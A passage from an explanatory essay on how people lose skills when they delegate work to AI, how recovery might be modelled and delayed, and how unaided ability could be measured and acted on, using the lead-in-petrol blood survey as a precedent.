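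When Dahmani and Bohbot combined both parts of that task, the correlation was only −0.15, which could easily have been chance. They warned against strong conclusions from such a small group. The cause of the general link between GPS use and poor navigation is also hard to know. *How is GPS used?* gives lack of practice as one of two explanations that researchers have proposed.

For the 38% figure for pilots, Park and colleagues cited *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), but that paper examined what pilots think about while automation is flying. The figure seems to come from the experiment by Casner and colleagues, in which six of 16 pilots failed to fly the published heading after abandoning a landing. Park and colleagues assumed that nearly all of these pilots would once have passed, but nobody had given them the same test earlier in their careers.

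A different task from the same experiment could have given a very different forgetting rate. Only one of the 16 pilots had trouble tuning a radio beacon, while 15 made at least one navigation error. For these two results, the formula gives forgetting rates that differ by a factor of about 40.

### The school test scores

The fifth rate is based on far more data. Park and colleagues used average mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Their equation, which had three fitted numbers, accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the scores.

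Park and colleagues used the share of each country's population that was online as the equation's measure of delegation. This ranged from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden in 2022. It is a weak measure of how much mathematics pupils delegate, because a pupil can be online all day and still do her own homework. The researchers accepted that curriculum reform, the pandemic and population change could also have affected the scores, and that their analysis can't establish a cause.

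The close fit may also be less impressive than it looks. An equation for change needs a starting value for each country, and Park and colleagues probably took those values from the countries' first scores. If so, much of the fit could reflect countries with high scores tending to keep them. Their comparison of three fitted numbers with the 16 in a rival model would then be unfair, because the rival model gave every country its own starting level.

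The PISA analysis used only the first equation and took delegation as given. The threshold comes from the two equations together, so even a perfect fit would not have tested it.

### How long recovery takes in the model

Park and colleagues wrote that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They estimated that recovery from zero skill takes about 1/(αε), which is 2,000 time units when ε is 0.01 and the learning rate α is 0.05, as in the simulations.

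That estimate assumes that skill keeps rising at its initial speed, which is very slow. In their equation, learning speeds up as skill returns. If people stop delegating, D is zero, the forgetting term disappears, and the equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

The time needed to get from zero to half of full skill is the integral of dH / [α(H + ε)(1 − H)] from 0 to ½. Splitting the fraction in two gives

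T = 1/[α(1 + ε)] × [ln((H + ε)/(1 − H))], taken from H = 0 to H = ½

= ln((1 + 2ε)/ε) / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε at 0.01, this is ln(102)/(1.01α), or about 4.6/α. At the simulations' learning rate, that is 92 time units, so 2,000 is about 22 times too long.

The article's results agree with the shorter time. In a separate test, Park and colleagues found that recovery times ranged from 28.0 time units when ε was 0.25 to 77.8 when it was 0.01. The formula gives almost exactly these numbers if people start from a skill of 0.01 instead of zero and recover to 0.5.

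A decade of delegation would also do much less damage than they claimed. If each time step is a year, people who start with a skill of 0.8 and delegate everything for ten years fall to 0.59. Once they stop delegating, they return to 0.8 in about 20 years, not centuries, though that is still longer than many of them would have left in their careers.

The PISA analysis gives a much lower learning rate, 0.013 a year, but this evidently describes how slowly national averages move and is a poor guide to how fast people can learn. The 15-year-olds who took the tests had learned their mathematics from nothing in about ten years. At the PISA rate, recovery from zero to one half would take about 350 years. Skill would disappear just as slowly, so after a decade of total delegation people would still have 96% of what they started with.

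In this model, people stay trapped mainly because they keep delegating. In the second equation, delegation falls only when γ(H − K) is greater than δD̄. Park and colleagues set γ and δ equal, so human skill would have to exceed the AI's capability by more than the average level of delegation. In a population that delegates 90% of its work, people would have to outperform the AI by more than 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. That is impossible if the AI's capability is 0.1 or higher, so nobody would choose to stop delegating. But skill would return if a regulator required people to work unaided or the AI became unavailable.

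Huang and Vishnoi (2026) reached a similar result with a separate model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. If people delegate a fixed share of their work, their skill settles at a single level wherever it started. With the values used in the paper's illustrations, people who delegate half their tasks end up with a third of full skill, and people who delegate none return to full skill from any level above zero. The trap appears only when people shift work to whichever method is performing better.

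In that model, a more capable AI leads more people into the trap, but the level of capability at which this happens depends on a person's starting skill and how much they delegate. Beginners are the most vulnerable, since even modest delegation can leave them permanently unskilled. Huang and Vishnoi also found that a better AI prolongs the period in which assisted performance looks better than unaided work would have been, so the loss would take longer to detect. They did not fit the model to data, and intended it to show what kinds of outcome are possible, not when to expect them.

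### Why real recovery could be slower

In both models, people can resume practice whenever they stop delegating. An experienced lawyer who has let her legal research lapse can probably do that. *The Comfort Trap* claims that even individuals recover slowly, and that London taxi drivers need years to rebuild what they lose after months of using GPS, but it gives no source. For a profession, the main difficulty is likely to be a shortage of people to teach the skill and places to learn it.

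Suppose a profession needs 10,000 skilled people and has 100 left, all of whom can teach. Each takes ten trainees through a five-year course, and graduates need five more years of practice before they can teach. If none of them retires, the profession is back to full strength after 15 years. With only ten teachers at the start, it would take 25 years.

So a profession with a tenth as many teachers takes less than twice as long to recover. Park and colleagues' equation gives a similar result, because recovery time depends on the logarithm of ε. If ε is 0.001 instead of 0.01, recovery from zero to one half takes about 138 time units instead of 92. Even a small remnant of skill therefore makes recovery much easier, and a profession without one may not recover.

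The teachers' ages matter as well as their number. In the example, graduates can't teach until ten years after the first course begins. If all the original teachers retire after five years, one group of trainees completes the course but has no experienced colleague to learn from afterwards. A profession could therefore have plenty of teachers when it discovers the problem and still be too late to reverse the loss.

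Trainees also need posts. A junior lawyer learns by doing work that clients pay for, which covers much of the cost of training her. If an AI system does that work more cheaply, the firm has to pay for her training itself. A firm that does this is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't, and its trainees may leave for a rival once they are useful. Reopening the posts could require a subsidy or a rule that applies to every firm.

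Some of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't fully explain it. A doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why. Trainees pick up this knowledge by working beside her and seeing what she reacts to. She can't write it down in a manual for them to use after she retires.

Equipment can disappear as well. A pilot who relearns how to navigate by radio beacon needs somebody to keep the beacons running. The delivery depot could teach its drivers the streets again fairly quickly, but by then its schedules might depend on every driver having live traffic data.

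An organisation may also have too few people. If the insurance office has cut jobs as its tool took over the claims, the remaining staff couldn't handle them all without the tool, even if they had kept all their skills. Hiring and training more people would add to the correction delay.

### What could speed recovery up

Written records help most when the people who wrote them understood what mattered. Engineers evidently did not learn of an essential impurity from the Fogbank records, but they could test the material and see that it was wrong. Records are less useful for a skill such as judging whether a witness is lying, where a learner may never find out which of his attempts were right. Video of experts working and explaining their decisions would preserve more than a manual, but somebody has to record it before the experts retire.

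A country could also bring in teachers from abroad. This would work well for surgery, which is much the same everywhere, but a lawyer from Milan can't teach English property law. Secret work, such as making material for nuclear warheads, is harder still to learn from foreigners. But countries that adopt the same AI systems within a few years of each other may all lose the skill at about the same time. The only practitioners left could then be in countries that adopted AI late or restricted it.

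An AI tutor with safeguards, like the one in the trial by Bastani and colleagues, could teach thousands of people at once and remove the limit of ten trainees per teacher. But Knowledge at Wharton described teachers as guiding the conditions and limits under which that tutor worked. People who still had the skill had therefore helped to set it up, so a profession that wants such a tutor would be wise to build it while its skilled members are still there.

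An AI teacher is useful when a profession decides to relearn a lost skill while its AI systems still work, but it can't help if those systems are unavailable. If people want the skill back because the AI makes persistent errors, its lessons may contain the same errors, and beginners are the least able to notice them.

### Skills that nobody needs back

Much of this effort would be pointless for a skill people don't need. Most adults with calculators would be slow at long division, and few suffer for it. Someone might reasonably expect AI to have the same effect on more tasks and free people to become good at other things.

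Park and colleagues argued that calculators are safe because their scope is narrow. They estimated that a calculator covers about 1% of everyday thinking tasks and that AI will cover about 80% by 2030, though they acknowledged that these are rough guesses. Scope appears in neither of their two equations, so a reader would have to study their computer code to see how it affects the results.

Park and colleagues extended the model to two skills that compete for the same time, to test whether people could gain by moving to other work. When AI took over the first skill and people left the saved time unused, the first skill collapsed and the second stayed level. When people spent all the saved time on the second skill, their average ability rose slightly above its starting level. But when AI became good at both skills, people lost both, however they divided their time. The researchers concluded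 that moving to other work delays the loss but doesn't prevent it.

The extension shows that the comparison with calculators holds only while AI is much better at some tasks than at others. It doesn't show that losing both skills would be harmful, because the model treats every loss of skill as bad and leaves out the benefit of the AI's work. If the AI did both tasks reliably forever, people might be better off without either skill.

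Whether losing a skill matters depends on whether people may have to take the task back, and on what else the skill supports. People will probably not have to take arithmetic back from calculators, because millions of separate devices are unlikely to fail on the same day and no supplier can withdraw them all overnight. An AI service that a few companies run from their own data centres is much easier to lose.

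The second test is whether people can still recognise a mistake. A shop assistant who can't do long division but can estimate will notice that a bill of £4,000 for three shirts is wrong. If she also loses the ability to estimate, she can no longer check the calculator. A lawyer may never need to draft a contract from scratch again, but she still has to recognise a dangerous clause, and she may have learned to do that by drafting contracts.

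A society also has to ask how quickly it would need the skills that do matter. If it could wait 15 years to have 10,000 practitioners again, it could let most of its current ones go and pay a hundred to keep practising and teaching. But a pilot has only seconds to respond when the autopilot disconnects, and it doesn't help that somebody else still knows how to recover from a stall.

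## Measuring skill without waiting for a disaster

The United States corrected one slow, widespread harm after measuring it, without a disaster to prompt the change. From the 1920s, oil refiners added lead to petrol to raise its octane cheaply. Cars released the lead into the air, and people breathed it in or swallowed it with dust and food. Nobody could trace the lead in a child's blood to a particular car on a particular day, but a laboratory could measure how much was there, and in the late 1970s the government did this for a national sample of people.

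### Lead in petrol and lead in blood

The National Center for Health Statistics published the first national estimates of lead in whole blood from a representative sample. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) describes how the survey worked. Between 1976 and 1980, it selected 27,801 people at random from 64 areas and asked 16,563 of them for blood. About 39% gave no sample. Children refused more often than adults, so the survey selected twice as many of them and weighted the results to match the population. With every 20 real samples, the laboratory received at least one disguised control sample to show whether its measurements were drifting.

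The controls mattered because the results changed so much. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) reported that average blood lead fell from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre between February 1976 and February 1980. The control samples showed no trend, so the fall was not caused by a change in the laboratory's measurements.

Schwartz and colleagues, who worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), compared the blood results with records of refiners' lead use. Both fell over the four years, and they rose and fell together with the seasons. After allowing for age, income, diet, smoking and many other factors, they found that among white participants each 100 tonnes of lead used per day added 2.14 micrograms per decilitre to blood lead. Refiners used an average of 426 tonnes a day, so petrol accounted for about 9 micrograms per decilitre (4.26 × 2.14). Screening programmes in New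 York, Chicago and Louisville showed the same relationship, and changes in paint and food could not explain it.

The Clean Air Act already let the EPA restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "may be reasonably anticipated to endanger the public health or welfare", so the agency did not have to wait for proof of injury. On 4 March 1985, it announced that the limit of 1.10 grams of lead per leaded gallon would drop to 0.50 that July and to 0.10 in January 1986 (EPA, 1985). Wilson (1985), in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, called this the agency's greatest step towards removing lead from petrol. The agency expected it to spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986.

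*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, by two people who worked on an earlier rule, reports that by 1999–2002 the share of young children with elevated blood lead was 98% lower than in 1976–1980. It attributes most of the decline to removing lead from petrol, and some to reducing lead in food and paint.

The lead case therefore had a signal, an investigator, a finding and an authority. The strictest limit took effect almost six years after the survey ended, whereas the last of the training requirements that followed the 2009 crashes took about ten years. But the EPA had already introduced the first federal rule on leaded petrol in 1973, before the survey began, and people had questioned the fuel about 50 years before that. The survey showed that blood lead fell as lead use fell, and it helped the EPA estimate what a further cut would achieve.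 Measurement thus helped to tighten an existing rule, which is probably easier than getting a first rule adopted.

Anyone investigating the loss of skill to AI would lack most of what the EPA had. Most jobs have no signal of lost skill because nobody regularly samples how well people such as lawyers or programmers work without AI. A statistics office could draw the sample, but no government appears to have assigned one to investigate. To reach a finding, the office would also need to know how much work people delegate to AI. Refiners had to report their lead use to the EPA every quarter, but AI companies keep most of their usage records private. In licensed professions such as medicine, the lack of authority is the least serious of these gaps, but most office work has no licensing body.

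Skill is also harder to measure than lead in the blood, because a surgeon and a tax adviser can take the same blood test but need different tests of skill. Blood lead falls once people stop taking in lead, but people have to practise a lost skill to regain it.

### Acting on a limit set in advance

A survey can show that ability is falling, but not when the decline calls for a response. Gomez and colleagues proposed tolerance-based monitoring to decide when to respond to standing conditions, which are continuing harms that never produce a distinct incident. They took the idea from finance. A payments company always loses some money to fraud and cannot treat every loss as an emergency, so it tracks its losses against a baseline and raises an alarm when they exceed a tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would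 be intolerable.

Banks could do this for their operational losses only after agreeing on what to count. Under Basel II, a set of international banking standards, they adopted common categories of loss and reported them consistently. Gomez and colleagues therefore put the steps for AI in this order:

1. Agree on categories of harm. OpenAI has counted users with mental health risk factors, while Anthropic has counted conversations that could weaken a user's control over their own life or judgement. The two overlap, but nobody can add them together.
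2. Measure continuously. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations and found the problem becoming more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that was a single research project.
3. Set the limits that trigger action. These could be a sudden rise above the baseline, a smaller rise that lasts for a set period, or a fixed level.

If regulators skip the first two steps, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline. Gomez and colleagues also warned that a reliable baseline needs a lot of data, and that there are still too few recorded AI incidents to provide one.

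In one respect, the method suits loss of skill better than the harms it was designed for. An employer can switch off a tool and measure what its staff can do without it, whereas nobody can switch off a chatbot's effect on a distressed user. A fall in unaided ability can then trigger the response before anybody is hurt. However, employers, schools and professional bodies would have to supply the data.

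### One skill, worked through

The invented health authority, whose doctors were finding fewer lesions without AI, could use this method for colonoscopy. It would measure the share of colonoscopies without AI in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A computer would choose at random which colonoscopies are done without AI, so that doctors could not keep the software for difficult patients. The baseline could be 28.4%, the rate in the Polish study before the software arrived, and the limit could be 25.4%, three percentage points lower. If the rate stayed below the limit for two quarters in a row, the authority would have to increase unaided practice in every hospital and send the doctors on a refresher course.

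The baseline has to stay fixed. If doctors lose 5% of their ability a year, their detection rate falls by about 1.4 points in the first year and by less in each later year. An authority that compared each year only with the previous one would never see a fall of three points, even though the rate would halve in 14 years.

It also needs enough colonoscopies to distinguish a real decline from chance. Statisticians usually ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a decline of a given size if it has happened. They combine this with a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a change when there has been none. The number needed in each period is

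n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For the fall in the Polish study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.0036 ≈ 820

The Polish researchers had 795 colonoscopies before and 648 after, so by the same formula they had about a 75% chance of detecting a fall of that size.

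One doctor's record cannot reliably show such a decline. The 19 Polish doctors did about 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the second period. At that pace, one doctor would take six years to do 820, and his ability might change again in the meantime. If he did 34 in each period and his detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, he would find adenomas in about eight patients instead of ten. An unusually healthy group of patients could easily cause that difference, and a statistical test would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting the decline.

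A registry that pooled the results of 24 such doctors would reach 820 procedures in three months. Halving the fall to be detected makes the required number about four times as large. To detect the three-point fall in the authority's rule, the registry would need about 3,430 procedures in each period, or roughly a hundred doctors working at the same pace. It should follow the same doctors over time, because some always find more than others and a change in who takes part could look like a change in skill.

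A three-point limit would leave time to act if the decline were slow. At a loss of 5% a year, the detection rate would fall to the limit of 25.4% in a little over two years. A ten-year correction would then finish after about 12 years, within the 18-year recovery window in the earlier example. At 10% a year, the rate would reach the limit in about one year, but the authority would have only eight more years to correct the loss. Agreeing on the response in advance would also help, because the authority would not spend years deciding what to do.

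The main objection is that patients might lose the benefit of a better tool. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors' detection rate was 7.6 percentage points higher with the software than before. If the software caused all of that improvement, such doctors doing 3,430 colonoscopies without it in a quarter would miss polyps in about 260 more patients than they would with it. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software, so their patients would lose close to nothing.

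The authority could spread the 3,430 over a year, which would cut the harm by three-quarters but delay each result. It could also give doctors recordings of colonoscopies in which experts had already identified the growths. Recordings put no patient at risk, and every doctor can watch the same ones, so the registry would need fewer of them. However, they test only whether a doctor notices a growth, not whether he moves the camera well enough to bring it into view.

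### Comparing the instruments

Other jobs allow other kinds of measurement, and each suits different skills.

| Instrument | Skills it covers | How often it can report | Does it separate AI from other causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks done without AI | Frequent tasks with a checkable result | Monthly or quarterly | Partly, if people who delegate less do the same tasks |
| Periodic unaided tests | Whatever fits in an exam or simulator | Every one to five years | Partly, with a similar comparison |
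| Drills with the tool switched off | A whole team's ability to keep working | Once or twice a year | Poorly |
| PIAAC | Adults' literacy, numeracy and problem solving | About every ten years | No |
| PISA | 15-year-olds' reading, mathematics and science | Every three or four years | No |

Random tasks work best when someone can check the result before it matters. In the insurance office, a computer could pick claims at random for the staff to settle alone, and the tool could check their answers before customers saw them, which would delay customers only slightly. Random selection would also solve the manager's earlier problem that the tool left the difficult claims to people. The staff's success rate had fallen from 80% to 60%, a drop large enough to detect with only about 80 claims in each period.

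Periodic tests suit rare events and knowledge that daily work seldom requires. A licensing board can give the same difficult case to a thousand doctors. But if the result affects their licences, doctors will revise for it, and the board won't learn how well they would do in a sudden outage. To find that out, the board could test a random sample at short notice, keep the results anonymous and keep some questions secret so it can reuse them. Doctors with nothing to gain may not try very hard, so it might be worth paying them for good answers.

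A test that people prepare for can also distort their training. If a board tests only how well doctors read scans, they will practise that and neglect the harder job of deciding whom to scan. The airline examiners who worried about familiar exercises had a similar problem. Changing the cases helps, but the new ones must be as difficult as the old ones or the board can't compare scores.

In a drill, an organisation switches off its AI tools for a day and keeps working. This can reveal problems that tests of individuals would miss, such as too few staff, missing passwords or a form that exists only inside the tool. However, it is hard to tell whether a team is slow because it has lost skill or because the drill disrupted its work, as Oh and colleagues warned about their four-day study. Repeated drills are more informative because the team gets used to the disruption, so a decline after the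 first few is harder to attribute to it.

An organisation that relies on staff to check AI output also has to know whether they would notice a mistake. It could plant known errors in the tool's output and count how many the staff catch. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that rules should require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override a system, instead of merely being present. It cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55% even when pilots could see the information they needed to catch the automation's mistake. Planted errors would show how common such lapses are in a hospital or law firm, but somebody would have to remove every planted error before it did harm.

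### What national surveys can and cannot tell

Two large OECD surveys already measure unaided ability. The Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC) tests people aged 16 to 65, usually at home with an interviewer present. The school survey, PISA, tests pupils under supervision. Both use representative samples, as the blood survey did, and allow comparisons between rounds and countries.

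PIAAC's latest round took place mostly in 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. By then, few adults could have lost much skill from relying on chatbots, so the round serves, almost by accident, as a baseline for the whole adult population in participating countries. The next round could show whether adults can still read a difficult text or work out a percentage without help.

PIAAC reports every ten years, so it could miss the eight-year deadline in the earlier example of a 5% yearly decline. It could also miss a collapse in legal research or diagnosis, because it tests general skills and its sample of a few thousand adults per country includes very few doctors or lawyers.

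It would also be hard to attribute a fall in either survey's scores to AI. Pupils' scores also change with their schools and families, and adults' scores change as the population ages or people migrate. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how much each person had delegated to AI and for how long. They could add questions about that to the surveys, but people who use AI heavily may differ from others in many ways. Researchers could make a better comparison by testing the same people in several rounds.

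*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to measure a country's readiness instead of individual skills. It sorts indicators into three groups: vulnerability (background conditions that make harm more likely), coping capacity (what a society can do straight after a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term measures). The paper applies the framework to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks, and suggests overreliance on AI and deskilling as subjects for future work.

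A trial using public data on Australia found several areas for improvement, such as medical stockpiles and the government's cybersecurity practice. The trial couldn't show whether the country was resilient enough, because there was no ideal level or set of comparable scores to measure it against. Up-to-date figures were also often hard to find.

For loss of skill, coping capacity might include the number of people who can do an essential job without AI. One of the cyber indicators Gandhi and colleagues suggested estimates a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals from its number of GitHub users. That number could grow while unaided ability fell, because a programmer who cannot work without an AI assistant can still have a GitHub account. An assessment of skill would need results from unaided tests rather than a count of accounts, diplomas or job titles.

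*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the framework to companies and to agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The adapted version is meant to measure what a company adds to resilience over time, whereas the original assesses a country at a single point in time. A developer could in principle get credit under such a measure for helping its customers stay in practice.

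### Work that keeps people in practice

Measurement and practice can sometimes be the same activity. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggested in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a system that divides work between AI agents and people should "perhaps occasionally" give people tasks it would normally give to an AI, to maintain their skills. Experts could also keep thinking about the work by explaining each judgement in writing or listing how a plan might fail.

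For junior staff, Tomašev and colleagues proposed a system that tracks each person's progress and assigns tasks slightly beyond their current ability. The AI would provide templates and share the work at first, then withdraw its help as the trainee improved. This addresses the loss of junior posts better than having trainees watch an AI work, because they would do the tasks themselves. But no trial has tested the proposal, and an employer would have to accept slower work for a benefit that might come years later.

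The tasks that teach a trainee the most are poor for measuring her skill. If the system gives her harder work as she improves, her success rate may stay at 70% for five years while she becomes an expert. A second trainee may also stay at 70% because the system gives him easier work when he struggles. To compare them, the employer should choose most unaided tasks for their training value, but pick some at random and use only those to measure ability.

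No known public programme yet tracks a profession's unaided ability against a baseline from before AI, sets a minimum, and requires somebody to act when ability falls below it. Parts of such a programme exist separately. PISA and PIAAC continue, airlines test pilots in simulators, and the US Navy still assesses its officers' ship handling.

### Which skills, and compared with what?

A country can't test every skill, so it makes sense to start with the ones people would need at short notice or to catch an AI system's mistakes. Any list of these skills will be partly wrong, because nobody knows which tools will fail or which tasks will matter in 20 years.

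A cheap precaution is to record baselines for many more skills than anyone plans to monitor. For example, a law society could give a random sample of its members a two-hour test of legal research without AI, store the questions, answers and marking rules, and repeat the test only if it became worried about a decline. Testing about 250 people each time would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a quarter of a standard deviation, which would move a typical lawyer from the middle of the profession to about the 40th percentile. The society would have to mark both sets of answers in the same way, preferably without telling the markers which year each came from. This would serve the same purpose as the disguised control samples in the blood survey.

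Where AI is already widespread, a baseline measured now would miss any skill already lost, though it would still reveal further decline. Old exam scripts or workplace records could help show earlier skill levels, if they survive and come from work done without AI.

The blood survey had no original baseline either, since refiners had been adding lead for about 50 years before it began. Researchers could still estimate the effect because they had records of how lead use varied between seasons and years. A skill registry could allow similar estimates if it recorded how much each person delegated. Hospitals that adopt a tool later, or lose it for a few months, would provide further comparisons. Unlike people who breathed in lead, people and hospitals choose how much to delegate, so these comparisons would be less reliable than a test from before AI.

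### Findings that bind no one

A good measurement can also fail to persuade a government to act. In May 1982, a British member of Parliament asked whether ministers would re-examine the country's evidence on leaded petrol in light of the American blood survey. The minister answered that only summaries were available and that he would study the details when he had them (Hansard, 1982). He added that American blood lead had by then fallen close to the British level.

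New Zealand had good evidence of its own. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* found that the country began reducing the lead in petrol in 1986, 14 years after the EPA's first moves, and stopped using leaded petrol in 1996, eight years after key research on local children was published. In both countries, no one was required to act on the evidence, and a minister could wait for more.

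The same could easily happen to a registry of doctors' skills. A hospital might argue that its patients were doing well, and it would probably be right as long as the software worked. More unaided practice would cost money immediately but would help only in an outage, which might never happen. The people paying for the practice would also decide whether the numbers justified it.

A law could make the finding harder to ignore. It could name the body that must respond when ability falls below the limit and give that body 90 days to state what it will do or why it will do nothing, as American and European rules already require after an air crash investigation. The registry would have to be independent of the hospitals and publish its results even if they were embarrassing. None of this would force a regulator to act well, since the FAA answered its auditors and still left them unsatisfied. For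 jobs without a licence, such as programming, a government might instead have to award contracts for essential systems only to firms whose staff pass a drill without AI.
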